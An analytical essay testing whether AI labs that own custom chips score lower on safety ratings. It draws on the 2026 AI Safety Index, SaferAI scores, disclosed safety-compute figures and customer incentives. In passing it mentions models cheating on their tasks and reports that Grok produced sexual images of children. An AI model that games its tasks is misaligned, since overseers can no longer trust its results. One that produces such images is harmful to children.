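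eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A reviewer on the panel likewise thought that the grades for current harms weren't fully representative.

The institute's ratings also partly reflect its own opinions. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that call and still test its models well. SaferAI has a different conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking.

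Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that the ratings published that month didn't take account of all its safety work. In the 2026 survey, it described its framework as fully implemented, while Anthropic called its own "substantially implemented" and OpenAI called implementation "in progress". Those answers put the companies in nearly the reverse order of their grades. One explanation is that a vaguer framework is easier to implement fully, which fits SaferAI's complaint about Google's wording. Another is that Google does more safety work than it writes down. An independent audit could show which is right, but the reviewers found no formal audit at Google.

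xAI, which had answered the survey for every previous edition, didn't answer this one.

### Testing the pattern

SaferAI's scores look like the best evidence that chip owners are less careful, but the gap could plausibly be chance. The four companies with a chip in service average 19%, and the three without (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) average 28%. If chips had nothing to do with the scores, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear 14% of the time, because 5 of the 35 ways to pick three companies out of seven produce one. With only seven companies, even if those three had taken the top three places, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 35, or 3%.

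The July 2026 grades are even weaker evidence because the result depends on whether OpenAI counts as a chip owner, which is debatable. Google and Meta average 1.67, and the three companies without a chip in service, including OpenAI, average 1.86. But OpenAI had finished designing its Jalapeño chip in November 2025. If it counts as an owner, the owners average 1.87 and the other two companies average 1.66.

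Chip ownership also goes along with other differences between the companies. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all large companies with other sources of income long before they built language models, which is why they could afford chip programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI began as AI laboratories with safety among their stated purposes. A low score for the first group could reflect their chips, their age, their size or the habits of companies that sell advertising and software, and the scores are not enough to tell which. xAI is an exception to this pattern, since it is a young AI laboratory without a custom chip and comes last or joint last among these companies with all three raters.

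The grades for each domain are more informative than the averages. Testing for dangerous abilities takes a lot of compute, so cheap chips should help most with risk assessment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all got a C+ in that domain. Google fell furthest behind Anthropic in governance, with a C- against a B. The reviewers complained that it was unclear who at Google could stop a release without its executives' agreement. Fixing that would require a board decision but no AI chips.

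In its survey, the institute asked how much outside testers could use a model before its release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both gave testers higher limits than ordinary customers but still capped their use, and both said the rate could depend on technical feasibility. If owning TPUs made Google generous with compute for outside testing, its answer would probably have differed from that of a company that rents chips.

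Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat undermined frameworks "across the board". Competition is a better explanation than chip ownership, because two of the four companies had their own chips in service and two didn't, and several of the revised promises depend on what rivals do.

### Before and after a chip

Comparing a company's safety record before and after it started developing its own chips removes some confounding factors, because its founding purpose and age hardly change. OpenAI is the obvious candidate because it began hiring chip designers in mid-2024 and finished its first design in November 2025.

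The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index came out in December 2024, after OpenAI had started hiring for its chip programme, so there is no grade from before the programme. OpenAI got a D+ or lower in that edition, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that summarises the results. It got a C+ in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and a C in July 2026. Taken alone, these grades might suggest that working on a chip made OpenAI safer and that finishing it made the company slightly less safe.

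To study this kind of change, researchers usually subtract the change at a similar company whose situation stayed the same, a method called difference-in-differences. Google owned TPUs throughout and also rose from a D+ or lower to a C. Anthropic had no chip of its own and rose from a C to a C+. Much of OpenAI's improvement therefore probably came from something all three shared, such as new laws, more public attention or better paperwork.

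OpenAI's later fall from a C+ is too small to explain. A C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 2.28, so it may have lost only a few hundredths of a point. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. No Jalapeño chip was serving customers by June 2026, so the chip could not yet have made OpenAI's compute cheaper and could have affected the company's behaviour only through plans and expectations.

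The ratings of companies whose chips didn't change moved just as much. xAI fell from a D to an F in about seven months, a drop of at least 0.35 points, which is larger than the gap between chip owners and the rest. Meta rose from a D to a D+ and from sixth place to fourth. The reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after it reshuffled its leadership. New leadership can evidently change a company's rating within a year, while a chip programme takes several years to pay off.

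A better test will be possible around 2028, if OpenAI has installed several gigawatts of its own chips and the raters have kept their methods stable. It will still need a comparison company, and Anthropic has not been an ideal one since it announced its own chip team in August 2026.

### What companies say they spend

Grades are an indirect measure of whether cheap chips lead to more safety work. A direct test would compare how much compute, money and staff each company uses for it, but few companies disclose any of these figures.

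EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an estimate Anthropic made in September that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. AI-driven research and development took about 12%. Anthropic suggested that tracking where compute goes might help people judge the pace of AI progress, so it seems to have published the safety share as part of a wider exercise.

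The institute asked companies in its survey how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting "10+" for a centre that works on the safety of the company's products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named their teams without saying how big they were.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% | Safety work as a share of AI research and development compute in one week |
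| Anthropic | About 1% | Extra compute for the newest filters on Claude's conversations |
| OpenAI | 20% | Share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, promised to one safety team over four years |
| OpenAI | About 20% | Compute for monitoring, relative to the inference it monitors |
| OpenAI | $2 million | Grants for outside research on AI and mental health |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Planned spending over 12 months from March 2026, with AI resilience as one focus |
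| Z.ai | 10 or more people | Technical staff in its product safety centre |

These figures cannot be compared. OpenAI's two 20% figures measure different things, and Anthropic's 6% leaves out the compute it uses to serve customers, including the compute that runs its filters. The foundation is OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and the same funding also pays for medical research. It is unclear what each company counts as safety. Work to stop a model from cheating on its tasks makes the model both safer and more useful, so one company might count all of it and another none.

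The bigger gap is that no share-of-compute figure seems to be public for Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta, the four companies with their own chips in service. The only such figures come from two companies that were renting chips, so they can't be compared with a chip owner's.

### Customers who want safe products

If customers leave a developer whose models misbehave, the lost sales may matter more than the price of chips. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. If about $6 billion of that went to research and development, and 6% of the $6 billion went to safety work, the safety compute would cost roughly $360 million, or $720 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year by the third quarter, so safety work would pay for itself if it prevented the loss of a little over 1% of revenue (somewhat more after allowing for the cost of serving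 those customers). Halving the price of chips would save about $360 million a year on the same work, or half a percent of revenue.

Customers could easily influence developers more than chip prices do, provided they notice differences in safety. Anthropic's pay-by-use customers can leave quickly, which may partly explain why it leads the safety ratings, although it also set out to be the careful developer before it had many customers.

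Customers now have slightly more information about model safety. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index meant to help buyers choose models. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether a model still refuses when users try common tricks. Models also have to keep answering harmless requests, because customers dislike needless refusals as well as dangerous answers, so a developer that tuned its model to please buyers would not always make it more cautious.

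Buyers also reward only the kinds of safety they can see. None of the nine companies in the July 2026 index scored better on existential safety than on current harms. Anthropic got a D+ on existential safety and a B- on current harms, and Google got a D and a C. These grades fit Tsoy's model, in which competition encourages businesses to invest in preventing ordinary errors. The support is weak, because the reviewers graded against a fixed standard and preparing for systems that don't exist yet is harder than stopping a chatbot from giving bad advice.

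The pressure also varies with how a company earns its money. A company that relies on its model for income loses money when the model's reputation suffers, but one that also rents out computing capacity can earn money from the rival its customers move to. The reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, partly over reports that Grok had produced large numbers of sexual images of children. xAI's parent, SpaceX, also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, whose customers may well have chosen Claude because they trust it more. Google, which sells TPUs to Anthropic, is partly in the same position.
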